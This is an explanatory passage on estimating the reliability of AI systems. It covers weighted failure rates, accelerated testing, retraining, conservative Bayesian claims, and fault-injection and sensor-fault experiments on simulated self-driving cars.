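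Suppose the braking system fails in 40 of 1,000 tests in fog and in 1 of 1,000 tests in clear weather. Pooling all the tests gives 41 failures in 2,000, or 2.05%, but this figure only reflects the tester's decision to run half the tests in fog. If fog makes up 1% of real use, the estimate is:

0.01 × 0.04 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00139, or 0.139%

The estimate depends on the profile as well as on the tests:

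| Assumed conditions of use | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Half fog, half clear (the raw test result) | 2.05% |
| 1% fog, 99% clear | 0.139% |
| 3% fog, 97% clear | 0.217% |
| 1% fog, 1% low sun, 98% clear | 0.338% |

If fog is really 3% of use, the failure rate is 56% higher than the tester thought. The same car can therefore be less reliable in one town than in another. A company that moves into a foggier town can recalculate the estimate without repeating the tests, as long as the fog there is similar to the fog it tested in.

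The last row shows what happens when a condition is missing from the list. In this example, the car fails in 20% of encounters in low sun, but the tester never thought of low sun and counted those hours as clear weather. The true rate is 2.4 times the estimate of 0.139%. Another 10,000 tests in fog and ordinary clear weather would make the tester more confident in the estimate without bringing it closer to the true rate.

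A cautious tester can allow for this by assuming that the system always fails in conditions outside the list. If those conditions make up 0.5% of driving, the estimate rises from 0.139% to 0.64%, and most of it comes from situations nobody has tested. To claim a failure rate below one in a million under this assumption, the tester would have to show that fewer than one encounter in a million falls outside the list.

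Importance sampling applies the same weights to individual tests. The tester draws difficult cases more often than they occur in use, then multiplies each failure by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the test. Fog made up 50% of the tests but only 1% of use, so each of the 40 failures in fog counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The one failure in clear weather counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted total is 40 × 0.02 + 1.98 = 2.78 failures in 2,000 tests, which again gives a failure rate of 0.139%.

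The single failure in clear weather counts 99 times as much as a failure in fog and makes up 71% of the estimate, so the estimate is fragile. One failure in 1,000 clear-weather tests is compatible at 95% confidence with a true clear-weather rate as high as 0.56%, which would put the overall rate near 0.6%. The stress tests made the estimate less precise, since 2,000 tests split equally between fog and clear weather give about the same precision as 1,400 drawn at random from ordinary driving. The engineers still learned something about fog, but they tested too little in clear weather, where most of the car's failures happen.

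Running extra tests in the hard condition helps much more when that condition causes most of the failures. In the earlier example with the three-frame filter, low sun accounted for 98% of the cases in which the network missed a pedestrian three times in a row. If the tester ran half the tests in low sun and weighted the results, 2,000 three-frame sequences would give about the same precision as 52,000 drawn at random. Testers who want a failure rate should therefore run a small trial in each condition first, then run the most tests in the conditions whose share of use and spread of results add most to the uncertainty.

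The weights depend on knowing how likely each test case is in real use. Automated searches for failures tend to produce cases whose likelihood is unknown. These cases can reveal defects, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

### Three kinds of acceleration

Pan and colleagues divide accelerated tests for AI into three types, following a 2023 paper by Hong and colleagues. Use-rate acceleration means running more task cycles in less time. Input-data acceleration means feeding the system harder or corrupted data. Environment acceleration means making the surroundings worse, for example with bad weather or faulty software tools.

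Use-rate acceleration most resembles the test of washing-machine bearings, and it suits the refund program well. A shop that receives 100 messages a day could run a month's worth, about 3,000, through the program in an hour. If the messages are a fair sample of real ones, the failure rate needs no correction. Butler and Finelli show that the testing time depends heavily on how often the system normally receives input. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing to reach their one-in-a-billion target, while one that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. They add that a person or program must also check each answer, which can take longer than producing it. For the refund program, a clerk may have to read all 3,000 messages.

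Speeding up a braking system's work is harder, because its neural network already processes 30 camera frames a second and has little idle time to remove. Engineers can run many simulated cars at once, but their result depends on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones.

A tester who uses harder data or a worse environment changes the mix of situations, and so has to weight the results by how often each situation occurs in real use. This works for fog, whose frequency is easy to look up. It may work for a failing order database if the shop has kept records of its outages. It doesn't work for images altered to fool the network, because an attacker's behaviour has no stable frequency. Pan and colleagues say such tests aim to find out how performance degrades and whether the system detects, contains and recovers from trouble. For AI agents, they want observations from real use before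 anyone turns results from simulated tasks and invented faults into failure rates.

### Repairs, retraining and old evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the system under test stays the same, but developers usually repair the faults a test exposes. Reliability-growth models are statistical models meant for this situation. The tester runs a program until it fails, the developers fix the fault, and the tester runs it again. The model uses the times between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become and how it will improve.

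Littlewood and Strigini consider these models useful for modest reliability targets but show that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In tests of one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure. The estimate increased less than fourfold while total testing time increased nearly twelvefold. Progress slows because faults that often cause failures show up early, leaving those that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

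Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to a small experimental program and extended it to their one-in-a-billion target. According to the model, the developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Faddi and colleagues (2025) applied growth models to a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They attacked it with two methods that slightly change the pixels to push the network towards a wrong answer, varying the size of the changes and the mix of the two methods. They then retrained the network and counted its mistakes during retraining. According to Pan and colleagues, the models followed the number of mistakes better when they included the mix of attacks, the size of the changes and a training setting called the learning rate. Accuracy could fall under attack and recover with retraining. Zheng, Clark and colleagues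 (2025) made the data public in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, and add that Faddi and colleagues also recorded when attacks succeeded.

The experiment shows how a network loses and regains accuracy, which a single test score could not. But a failure here means a wrong label on a deliberately altered photograph, within a chosen range of attacks, so the fitted curves do not predict how often the network would mislabel ordinary photographs. The curves also cannot be weighted to give an overall failure rate, because nobody knows what share of photographs in use would be altered in this way.

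Retraining also differs from the repairs in growth models. Most of these models assume that a repair removes a fault and leaves the rest of the program as good as before. Littlewood and Strigini consider this assumption risky even for conventional software, where a bad repair can do unlimited harm and only a long run without failure can restore confidence. A programmer can at least identify the changed lines, but retraining may adjust millions of weights together, so a network that has learned to recognise pedestrians at night may have become worse at recognising them in fog.

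Pan and colleagues therefore treat a model update as a repair whose effect developers have to measure. In their scheme, evidence is no longer valid once the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change, and developers must retest whatever the change affects. The same applies when a supplier replaces its language model with a newer version, even if the shop has not changed its refund program.

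If developers retrain the camera network in a combined system but don't change the braking controller, earlier test results for the controller are still valid, because the controller responds to every sequence of "obstacle" and "no obstacle" reports as it did before. The network's measured miss rates are out of date, though, and so is any estimate of how often it misses a pedestrian three times in a row.

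### Making cautious use of earlier evidence

Restarting the assessment from nothing after every update takes a lot of testing and ignores the reasons developers usually have to think the new version is good. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine that belief with the test results, but the estimate depends on how likely the assessor considers every possible failure rate, which few people could specify. With a conservative Bayesian method, the assessor states only one or two beliefs about the failure rate and assumes the worst about everything else.

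Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the view that safety claims are rarely certain, so expert judgement will continue to play a part. Suppose an expert is 99.9% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. In the worst case, the system fails on every demand if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. This is 11 times the figure in the expert's claim, mostly because of the 0.1% chance that the expert is wrong.

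The same caution can be applied to an updated network. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any new tests, that the update fails in at most one trial in 10,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails in at most one in 1,000. The least favourable assumption is that the network is only just as good as believed or, if the belief is wrong, only just worse than the target. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the target is at least:

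0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 830 trials, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure rule. If the assessor starts only 50% confident, it takes about 3,270 trials, so a belief that weak doesn't reduce the testing needed.

The assessor still has to justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for estimating this from a development method's record. If the method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor began with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight good updates would therefore give 90%, if the ninth is the same sort of update as the others. But the zero-failure rule applies to those eight as well. Showing with 95% confidence that any one of them failed in fewer than one trial in 10,000 would have required about 30,000 trials of that update without a failure.

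## Experiments that inject hardware and software faults into driving systems

A driving computer can malfunction as well as process a difficult image incorrectly. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in a chip, and a programming mistake can corrupt a number passed between parts of the software. Researchers study the effects by injecting such faults into software that drives a simulated car.

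### Where to put the fault

In the invented braking car, a tester could inject a fault at four places between the camera and the brakes:

- A bit in the processor or the memory.
- A weight or an activation of the network. Training fixes the weights, while the network calculates its activations, or intermediate results, afresh for every frame.
- A module's output, such as the report "obstacle" or the distance to it.
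- An actuator command to the throttle, brakes or steering.

An error that starts early on this path has many chances to disappear. Suppose a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format. Flipping its last bit changes it to 0.50000006, which will hardly ever matter, but flipping the first bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which may well ruin the network's output. Even then, the braking controller tolerates a single wrong "no obstacle", and on an empty road the mistake is harmless. A tester who overwrites the throttle command skips all these stages. A 5% failure rate for corrupted commands would therefore be much less alarming than the same rate for flipped bits.

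*AVFI* (2018), by Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, presented an early tool for injecting faults into a whole simulated vehicle, when most researchers tested the neural network alone. The tool could corrupt sensor data, the network, the hardware or the timing of messages, but the first results covered only sensor faults and delays. Delaying the network's commands by up to two seconds, without changing them, significantly increased traffic violations per kilometre.

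In *Kayotee*, Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) tested NVIDIA's driving software by injecting faults into processor registers, module outputs and actuator commands. Two fault-free runs of the same scenario are never quite the same, because the car and the simulated traffic keep reacting to each other. So they recorded a normal range for each value over many fault-free runs, and counted a value as wrong only if it fell outside that range. They published no numerical results because the software was proprietary.

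### Predicting which faults are dangerous

Numbers for two industrial systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, came from Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their tool, DriveFI, can inject faults at random or use a statistical model to choose faults that are likely to be dangerous. It measures danger by the car's safety potential:

δ = *d*safe − *d*stop

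Here *d*safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d*stop is the distance it needs to stop when braking as hard as is comfortable. While δ is positive, the car can stop in time. Jha and colleagues calculate δ both ahead and sideways, and treat the edge of the lane as an obstacle.

Jha and colleagues look for faults that reduce δ from a positive value to zero or less. Simulating one fault takes several minutes, so they first predict its effect with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a probability distribution for each variable given the ones that feed into it. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software. For example, the planned throttle influences the smoothed throttle command, which influences the car's speed at the next step. They trained the network on simulated drives with and without random faults.

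To assess a fault at a given moment, DriveFI takes these steps:

1. It starts from the values recorded at that moment in a fault-free drive.
2. It sets one variable to the faulty value and removes the arrows leading into it.
3. It calculates the most likely speed, heading and position one step later.
4. It works out the stopping distance from there and recalculates δ.

The second step treats the fault as an intervention. In ordinary driving, a high throttle is evidence of a clear road, because the software accelerates when there is room. When a fault forces the throttle open, the throttle setting is not evidence about the road, so the model must omit the usual connection between the two.

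In one DriveFI example, the car is accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) when another driver changes lanes in front of it. This cuts the safety potential from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car speeds up, the safety potential becomes negative, and even maximum braking can't prevent the collision.

The timing matters because the same fault a few seconds earlier might well have done no harm. By a rough calculation, the car needs 112 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Going 0.3 metres per second faster adds 2 metres to that distance, and going 2.9 metres per second faster adds 20 metres.

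### Comparing random and targeted faults

For the targeted tests, Jha and colleagues defined 41 types of fault. Each sets one module output to a fixed wrong value, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle, for a single scene (one camera frame). An Apollo driving scenario has 2,400 scenes, so there are 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days.

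The model searched three such scenarios, or 7,200 scenes, and selected 561 faults in under four hours. When Jha and colleagues simulated these faults, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. The 460 faults occurred in only 68 scenes. Several weeks of random testing, with 5,000 injections, produced no hazards.

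Jha and colleagues claim a 3,690-fold speed-up, but they get this figure by comparing 615 days for one scenario with four hours for three. They also leave out the 54 hours they spent simulating the selected faults. Counting all three scenarios and the simulations gives a factor of about 760. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the exhaustive search at 272 days, which would reduce the factor to about 340.)

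The selected faults caused 460 hazards and the random tests caused none, but this comparison also needs care because the two campaigns injected different faults. The random tests included 2,400 bit flips in the graphics processor, all on NVIDIA's software because the injection tool was incompatible with the Apollo set-up. The 561 selected faults were wrong module outputs, all in Apollo. A flipped bit has to persist through many more stages than a wrong module output before it can affect the car's motion.

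Jha and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, injecting the same 41 fault types one at a time in randomly chosen scenes, and again found no hazards. Targeting therefore helps, though the random result is not very surprising. If the 460 faults were the only dangerous ones among the 295,200 possible in the three scenarios, a random injection would hit one about once in 640 attempts. A tester would need about 1,900 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one.

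Random and targeted injection also measure different things. Since none of the 2,400 random bit flips caused a hazard, we can say with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure rule, that fewer than one in 800 such flips would cause one in those three NVIDIA scenarios. The 82% from the targeted tests measures how well the model picks dangerous faults, not the probability that a randomly chosen fault is dangerous. But the 460 dangerous faults are far more useful to an engineer who wants to repair the software than the 2,400 harmless ones.

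### Why most faults disappeared

Only 1.9% of the bit flips in NVIDIA's software silently changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. Jha and colleagues assume that backup systems would handle those cases, but their experiment did not show this.

One of the three reasons they give for the masking is that the software recalculates its commands 60 to 100 times a second. A wrong command that lasts a sixtieth of a second hardly changes the speed of a heavy car, and the next calculation starts from fresh sensor data.

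Filtering and smoothing also help. Both systems use a Kalman filter to combine their sensor readings, which mixes each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. Suppose the filter predicts an obstacle at 40 metres and gives new readings a weight of one fifth. A corrupted reading of 80 metres moves the estimate only to 48 metres, and correct readings then pull it back. But ten corrupted readings in a row would move it to about 76 metres, so this filter has the same weakness as the three-frame one. After the filter, a controller smooths the commands so that the car makes no sudden changes.

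The last reason is that most scenes leave a margin for error. In one Apollo scenario, where all the other vehicles were in another lane, the model identified no dangerous single fault. In the other two, the dangerous moments came when the software first registered a pedestrian and when the car began to brake. Bends were also dangerous if the lane markings disappeared from the software's record and there was no car ahead to follow.

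The three reasons apply less well to faults that last. Jha and colleagues found that some brief processor faults caused wrong object labels for up to eight frames, long enough to get past the braking controller's three-frame filter. They also corrupted module outputs for 10 to 100 scenes in a row, and a few of these runs ended in hazards. In one run with 30 corrupted throttle commands, the software braked and removed the extra speed. In another run, the same number of corrupted commands came when the car had too little time left to stop.

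NVIDIA's software had a separate network for finding free road space, so the car stayed safe even when a fault deleted an obstacle from its record. Apollo had no such network and was more vulnerable to this fault.

### Faults that stay in the network's weights

DriveFI did not flip bits in the memory that holds the network's weights, because Jha and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect it. These codes can repair one flipped bit in a stored word, but if two bits flip, they can only detect the error. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues therefore flipped two bits in a single weight and left them flipped for the whole drive. Recalculating the command 60 times a second does not help against such a fault, because the network uses the same wrong weight on every frame.

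Schmedding and colleagues tested two systems in simulation. Learning by Cheating is a research system in which one network turns a camera image into five points for the car to follow. Openpilot is a driver-assistance system that works with more than 250 car models and requires the driver to be ready to take over. For each system, they compared faults in 1,000 randomly chosen weights with faults of the same kind in the 500 and the 50 weights that contributed most to the network's accuracy, by a standard estimate.

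| Weight with two flipped bits | Learning by Cheating: accidents | Openpilot: hazards | Openpilot: accidents | Openpilot: driver takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 5.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| Among the top 500 | 12% | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Among the top 50 | 14% | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Targeted faults caused hazards about twice as often as random faults in Learning by Cheating and up to nine times as often in openpilot. But random faults caused hazards too, so DriveFI's finding of no hazards in random tests does not hold for faults that persist.

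Learning by Cheating has no safety checks, and every hazard ended in an accident. In one case a fault displaced only one of the five points, and the car took a corner too wide and hit a wall. Openpilot had few accidents because it returns control to the driver when, for instance, its planner can find no workable path. This protection depends on the driver reacting in time, and it worked less well against the targeted faults. The planner's alert appeared in 19.8% of the random tests but only 4% of the tests on the top 50 weights, which suggests that the targeted faults more often produced wrong but plausible outputs.

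Schmedding and colleagues also tried Ranger, a method that limits each activation to its range in fault-free drives. Two faults in the early and middle layers of Learning by Cheating had caused an accident in every run, and with Ranger they caused none. Two faults in the last layers still caused accidents in 100% and 78% of runs. An activation there goes almost directly into the output, and a value within the normal range can still be wrong.

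Because the memory can detect a double flip, a car's computer could respond by reloading the weights or stopping the car. The tests did not include this defence, and the simulated cars kept driving with the damaged network.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found an even larger gap between random and selected faults in openpilot. With random double flips, the car followed too closely in 0.5% of drives and left its lane in 1%, almost the same rates as without faults. These rates rose to 31% and 68% when bits were selected for their effect on driving, and to 42% and 76% when the faults were also injected at dangerous moments. The choice of bits therefore mattered more than the timing, whereas the effects of DriveFI's single-scene faults depended heavily on timing. One likely reason is that a damaged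 weight is still damaged when a dangerous moment arrives.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the ranking of weights that Schmedding and colleagues had used, and found it hardly better than choosing weights at random. The two studies differ in their driving scenarios, in which bits they flipped within the chosen weights, and in whether the fault was present from the start. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, so a ranking that worked in one set-up may not find the dangerous weights in another.

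Radiation flips bits regardless of their effect on driving, so the random tests are the better guide to accidental faults. The high figures for selected bits matter more if an attacker can alter the memory. To estimate how often accidental faults would cause crashes, an engineer would also need to know how often uncorrected bit flips occur in real cars.

### When the controller absorbs the error

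In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025) showed that a wrong weight doesn't always lead to a wrong manoeuvre in a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane. A network called YOLOP finds the lane markings in the camera image, and a simple formula steers the car towards the centre.

The TIARA method has two stages. The first flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights in turn and measured how far each flip moved the estimated lane centre in a few still images. The second took the 1,000 worst faults for each of nine combinations of road and weather, and simulated the whole drive with each fault. The two stages took about 6,650 hours of computing, while simulating a drive for every fault would have taken at least 264,000 hours, or 30 years.

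Hegde and colleagues report that the controller masked 99.1% to 99.8% of these faults, even though they were the worst from the first stage. The remaining 0.2% to 0.9% sent the car out of its lane, twice in daylight, three times at night and nine times in rain, when drops on the camera added to the network's errors. Judging faults by their effect on still images would therefore greatly overstate how many endanger the car.

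The masking figures depend on the test oracle, under which a fault counted as masked if the car stayed in its lane, even if the steering wheel swung about. At night with an obstacle, 70% of the faults exceeded the researchers' threshold for a severe steering disturbance. The car was also travelling at only 12 km/h, so it moved 17 centimetres between frames. At 100 km/h it would move 1.4 metres, and the controller would have far less road in which to correct a mistake. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds.

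They repeated ten of the faults with the network running on a real vehicle computer, and the simulated car left its lane in the same number of runs as before. This supports the simulation, but ten runs are too few to confirm the masking rate.

Targeting helped less in the study by Hegde and colleagues than in the other studies. When they sampled faults only from the network's sensitive layers, severe steering errors on a winding road occurred in 58.9% of tests, compared with 55.2% when they sampled from all layers. Targeting mainly saved time, because they could skip the layers in which faults had no effect.

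### Do end-to-end networks mask fewer faults?

DriveAV and Apollo are modular, with separate software for recognising objects, planning a path and controlling the car. An end-to-end network replaces several of these modules and computes a path or a steering command from the camera image. It might mask fewer faults, because there are fewer places for a filter or an independent check. A brief error could also carry over from frame to frame if the network feeds its internal state into the next calculation, like the openpilot network that Schmedding and colleagues tested.

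Some faults should still be masked. Learning by Cheating still passes its five points to a conventional controller, and a fault in the part of the network for left turns has no effect while the car is going straight. An empty road also leaves the same room for error whatever software is driving. Random faults caused accidents at a much higher rate in Learning by Cheating (5.9%) than in openpilot (0.1%), but openpilot could hand control to a driver, so the difference can't be attributed to the network alone.

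Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, tested a modular system and a simple end-to-end network called PilotNet on embedded hardware connected to a simulator. When 10% of camera frames failed to arrive, the modular system completed 89% of its sharp turns and PilotNet 85%. The manoeuvre made a bigger difference than the system, since the modular system completed only 55% of its overtaking attempts with the same loss of frames. Missing frames are a milder fault than wrong values, and PilotNet only steers, so these results are weak evidence about larger networks that control the whole car.

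The most recent driving network in these experiments, from openpilot 0.10.3, has a redesigned architecture and stores its weights in 16 bits instead of 32. Zhao and colleagues found that selected bit flips still made the car follow too closely in 35% of drives and leave its lane in 50%, while neither happened without a fault. Flips in weights chosen by the older ranking never made the car follow too closely and made it leave its lane in only 2.5% of drives. This suggests that the newer network also tolerates many faults and remains vulnerable to a few. Zhao and colleagues did not test random flips on this version, so it is unclear whether it masks accidental faults as well as the older one did.

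## Experiments with degraded sensors and false perceptions

Testers can also simulate a dirty lens, low sun or a misread image while leaving the car's computer intact. They either degrade the images before they reach the network or overwrite the network's output.

### Changing the input or the output

A tester might change the input to the invented braking car by adding simulated raindrops to the camera frames. The braking controller then responds to whatever errors the network makes. The tester doesn't have to guess which errors rain causes, but needs realistic images for every frame, and the result applies only to that network and camera. This method may also test the controller very little. If the network detects obstacles well despite the rain, the controller never receives three false reports of "no obstacle" in a row, so the tester doesn't learn how the car would respond to them.

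Overwriting the network's output takes less work than degrading its sensor input. The tester can put the controller into any situation immediately, without producing images, and can reuse the test after the developers replace the network. But someone has to decide which errors to inject, how often they occur, how long they last and which occur together.

A perception-error model is a way of making those decisions systematically. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the general form:

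PEM(*W*) = *W* + ε

*W* is the true state of the car's surroundings, and ε is the error that the sensors and the network introduce. The simulator takes the true position of each object, alters it and passes the result to the control software. Researchers include different errors in ε. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), for instance, concentrates on missed objects and measurement noise. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* that some of these models start from objects in the simulation, so they can remove or displace a pedestrian but can't add one that isn't there.

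The model also has to reproduce the timing of errors. If the network misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.000125. If the overall rate is still 5% but each miss is followed by another 80% of the time, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, which is 256 times higher. A tester who copied only the 5% miss rate from real data would hardly ever see the braking controller drop a pedestrian. Some researchers therefore fit models to recorded perception errors so that the models also reproduce how one error follows another.

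### Choosing dangerous moments

Most injected errors do no harm because of when they occur. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) used hazard analysis to choose the dangerous ones. Their method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the accidents to be avoided and works back to the commands that could cause them. A year later, DriveFI used a statistical model for the same purpose.

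They tested an early version of openpilot, which kept its distance from the car ahead and stayed in its lane. For each command, such as accelerating or braking, they asked in which situations giving or withholding it would be dangerous. They described each situation by its headway time, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed, and its relative speed, which is one's own speed minus that of the car ahead. They considered a headway time of about two to three seconds safe.

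For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres behind one travelling at 25, has a headway of 1.5 seconds and is closing the gap. Accelerating or failing to brake would be dangerous here. If the car in front were travelling at 35 metres per second, neither would count as dangerous in the analysis, because the gap would be growing. The injection program corrupted the data from the radar, the camera or the car's own sensors only once a dangerous combination had occurred.

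Rubaiyat and colleagues report that this approach exposed more kinds of hazard than random injection. They corrupted both the camera images and the lane positions calculated from them. The image tests are weak evidence about openpilot itself because its vision software was not public. The researchers instead used a small network of their own, with ten neurons in its hidden layer, and ran it on recorded road images.

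Using the same analysis, a tester of the braking controller would focus on the moment in TRACK when the pedestrian is just outside stopping distance. The tester would also focus on BRAKE when the car is stationary, because one false "no obstacle" is then enough to release it.

### Faults in cameras and laser sensors

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, in the hope that one sensor will make up for the other's weaknesses. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works on Baidu's Apollo in simulation. Their tool, FADE, can imitate 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults. Some are damage, such as a cracked lens or a sensor knocked out of position. Others come from the surroundings, such as snow on the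 lens or laser pulses from another car's LiDAR.

FADE can vary the settings of each fault. To simulate rain on the lens, it draws streaks of random length and angle across the image. Under a streak, it mixes each pixel's original brightness with random noise. If the streak is 60% transparent, a pixel with brightness 200 and a noise value of 50 becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140.

Tian and colleagues created 100 driving scenarios for each fault, on motorways, city streets and junctions. FADE first runs each scenario without the fault. If the car breaks no safety rule, the tool injects the fault and runs the scenario again, while a search program adjusts the settings to make the drive more dangerous and push the car further off its original path. A scenario counts against Apollo only if more than five versions of the fault lead to a violation. This threshold helps rule out coincidences, because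 even fault-free runs vary, as they did in the Kayotee tests.

Averaged over ten repetitions, the same kind of trouble had very different effects on the two sensors:

| Cause | Scenarios with violations, camera affected | Scenarios with violations, LiDAR affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned | 0.6 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 of 100 | 90.6 of 100 |
| Rain on the sensor (for LiDAR, also snow or mud) | 10.2 of 100 | 85.8 of 100 |
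| Strong light | 28.1 of 100 | 65.7 of 100 |

Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo's reliance on LiDAR to locate obstacles, while it uses the camera more to recognise them. Turning the LiDAR by 5 degrees would shift the apparent position of an obstacle 50 metres ahead sideways by 4.4 metres, more than the width of a lane. Having both sensors therefore protects Apollo against many camera faults but much less against LiDAR faults.

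Among the camera faults, a cracked lens caused violations in the most scenarios (34.2), while mist on the lens caused them in almost none (0.2). Cracks and blur destroy the outlines of objects, whereas thin mist mostly lowers the contrast. A shift in colour balance caused violations in 9.4 scenarios because Apollo misread traffic lights. When the image was reddish, the car stopped at green lights, and when it was yellowish, the car mistook yellow lights for green and drove on.

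Strong light is a common-cause fault because it can dazzle the camera and the LiDAR at the same time. Tian and colleagues found that this made violations considerably more frequent, because neither sensor could supply the information the other was missing.

FADE searches for the most harmful settings of each fault, so "95 of 100" means that some misalignment caused a violation in 95 scenarios, not that a typical one would. The numbers are not crash rates, because violations include not just collisions but also speeding, running a red light, getting in another road user's way, and failing to reach a destination that the car reached without the fault. Under the last rule, a car that detected that its LiDAR was misaligned and pulled over safely would count as having failed. To weight the results by real use, a tester would need to know how often each fault occurs on the road and how severe it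 usually is.

The results also depend on how the tool simulates each fault. Tian and colleagues repeated some tests with an existing set of simpler image and LiDAR distortions, using the same scenarios and search. Rain affecting both sensors caused violations in 25.8 scenarios with the simpler distortions and 38.7 with FADE's. Misaligned sensors caused violations in 52.5 and 95.9 scenarios, respectively. They present this as evidence that FADE is more effective. It does find more violations, but harsher simulated rain is not necessarily more realistic.

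### False perceptions at a junction

Nascimento and colleagues bypassed the sensors of a simulated self-driving car and altered the information its control software received. They call these false perceptions hallucinations. The car approaches a junction without traffic lights, where five cars on the crossing road have the right of way. Conventional control software predicts when there will be a gap between those cars, then adjusts the throttle and brakes to arrive in the middle of it.

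The study used 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them, with the same ordinary sensor noise in both groups. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a collision with and without the injected error. The approximate collision rates below are derived from the study's statistical model.

| Injected error | Odds ratio | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
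| A real car is missing | 5.20 | 6.4% |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| All cars appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| A car is invented | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| The information arrives late | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| All cars appear too near or too far | 1.46 | 1.9% |

The injected errors raised the overall collision rate from about 1.3% to 3.9%. Missing cars and blank regions did the most harm. The effect of the last error type could have been due to chance. An invented car more than doubled the odds of a collision, presumably because the control software is always choosing between gaps and a false car can make it give up a safe one.

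The details depend heavily on this particular junction, where all the traffic came from the left, and the errors might well rank differently at another. Turning the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while turning them to the left made no significant difference. Hiding or inventing the first car in the row raised the odds sixfold, but doing the same with the third car lowered them to a quarter of the normal level. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, and one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

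Nascimento and colleagues also varied how long the errors lasted. In the "intermittent" runs, the program injected the error with a probability between 1% and 50% about every 15 milliseconds. In the "permanent" runs, it applied a probability from the same range only once, at the start, so the error either lasted for the whole run or never appeared. The odds ratios were 2.34 for intermittent errors and 3.86 for permanent ones.

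This comparison understates how much duration matters. The five probabilities average about 18%, so more than four-fifths of the "permanent" runs contained no error. If those runs had the normal collision rate, about one in five of the runs with a permanent error must have ended in a collision, compared with 3% of the intermittent runs. The control software continually recalculates its plan and seems to recover from most brief errors but not from lasting ones.

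The study's second measure is harder to trust. At their closest point, the self-driving car and the nearest crossing car were an average of 8.62 metres apart without injected errors, and 1.73 metres closer in the "permanent" runs. If errors in 18% of the runs had caused the whole reduction, they would have shortened the distance by about 9.5 metres in each of those runs, which is impossible because the average was only 8.62 metres to begin with. Something else must have differed between the two groups, perhaps the timing of the software. The collision figures look more reliable, since runs with error probabilities of 1% and 5% had no more collisions than runs without injection.

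### When one module's errors trigger another's

FADE and the junction study both count what happens to the car, while another approach records when each perception module makes an error and estimates how errors spread between modules. Fenglian Pan and colleagues did this in 2024 with a simulated car that had three modules. One detected objects in camera images, another detected them in LiDAR data, and the third combined their results to locate each object. According to Zheng and colleagues, Pan's team injected errors at chosen times and with chosen probabilities, and logged the errors in every module.

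The model gives each module an error intensity, which is the rate at which it is expected to produce errors at a given moment, considering what has happened so far. For the module that locates objects, the intensity has three parts:

intensity = baseline + errors triggered by camera detection + errors triggered by LiDAR detection

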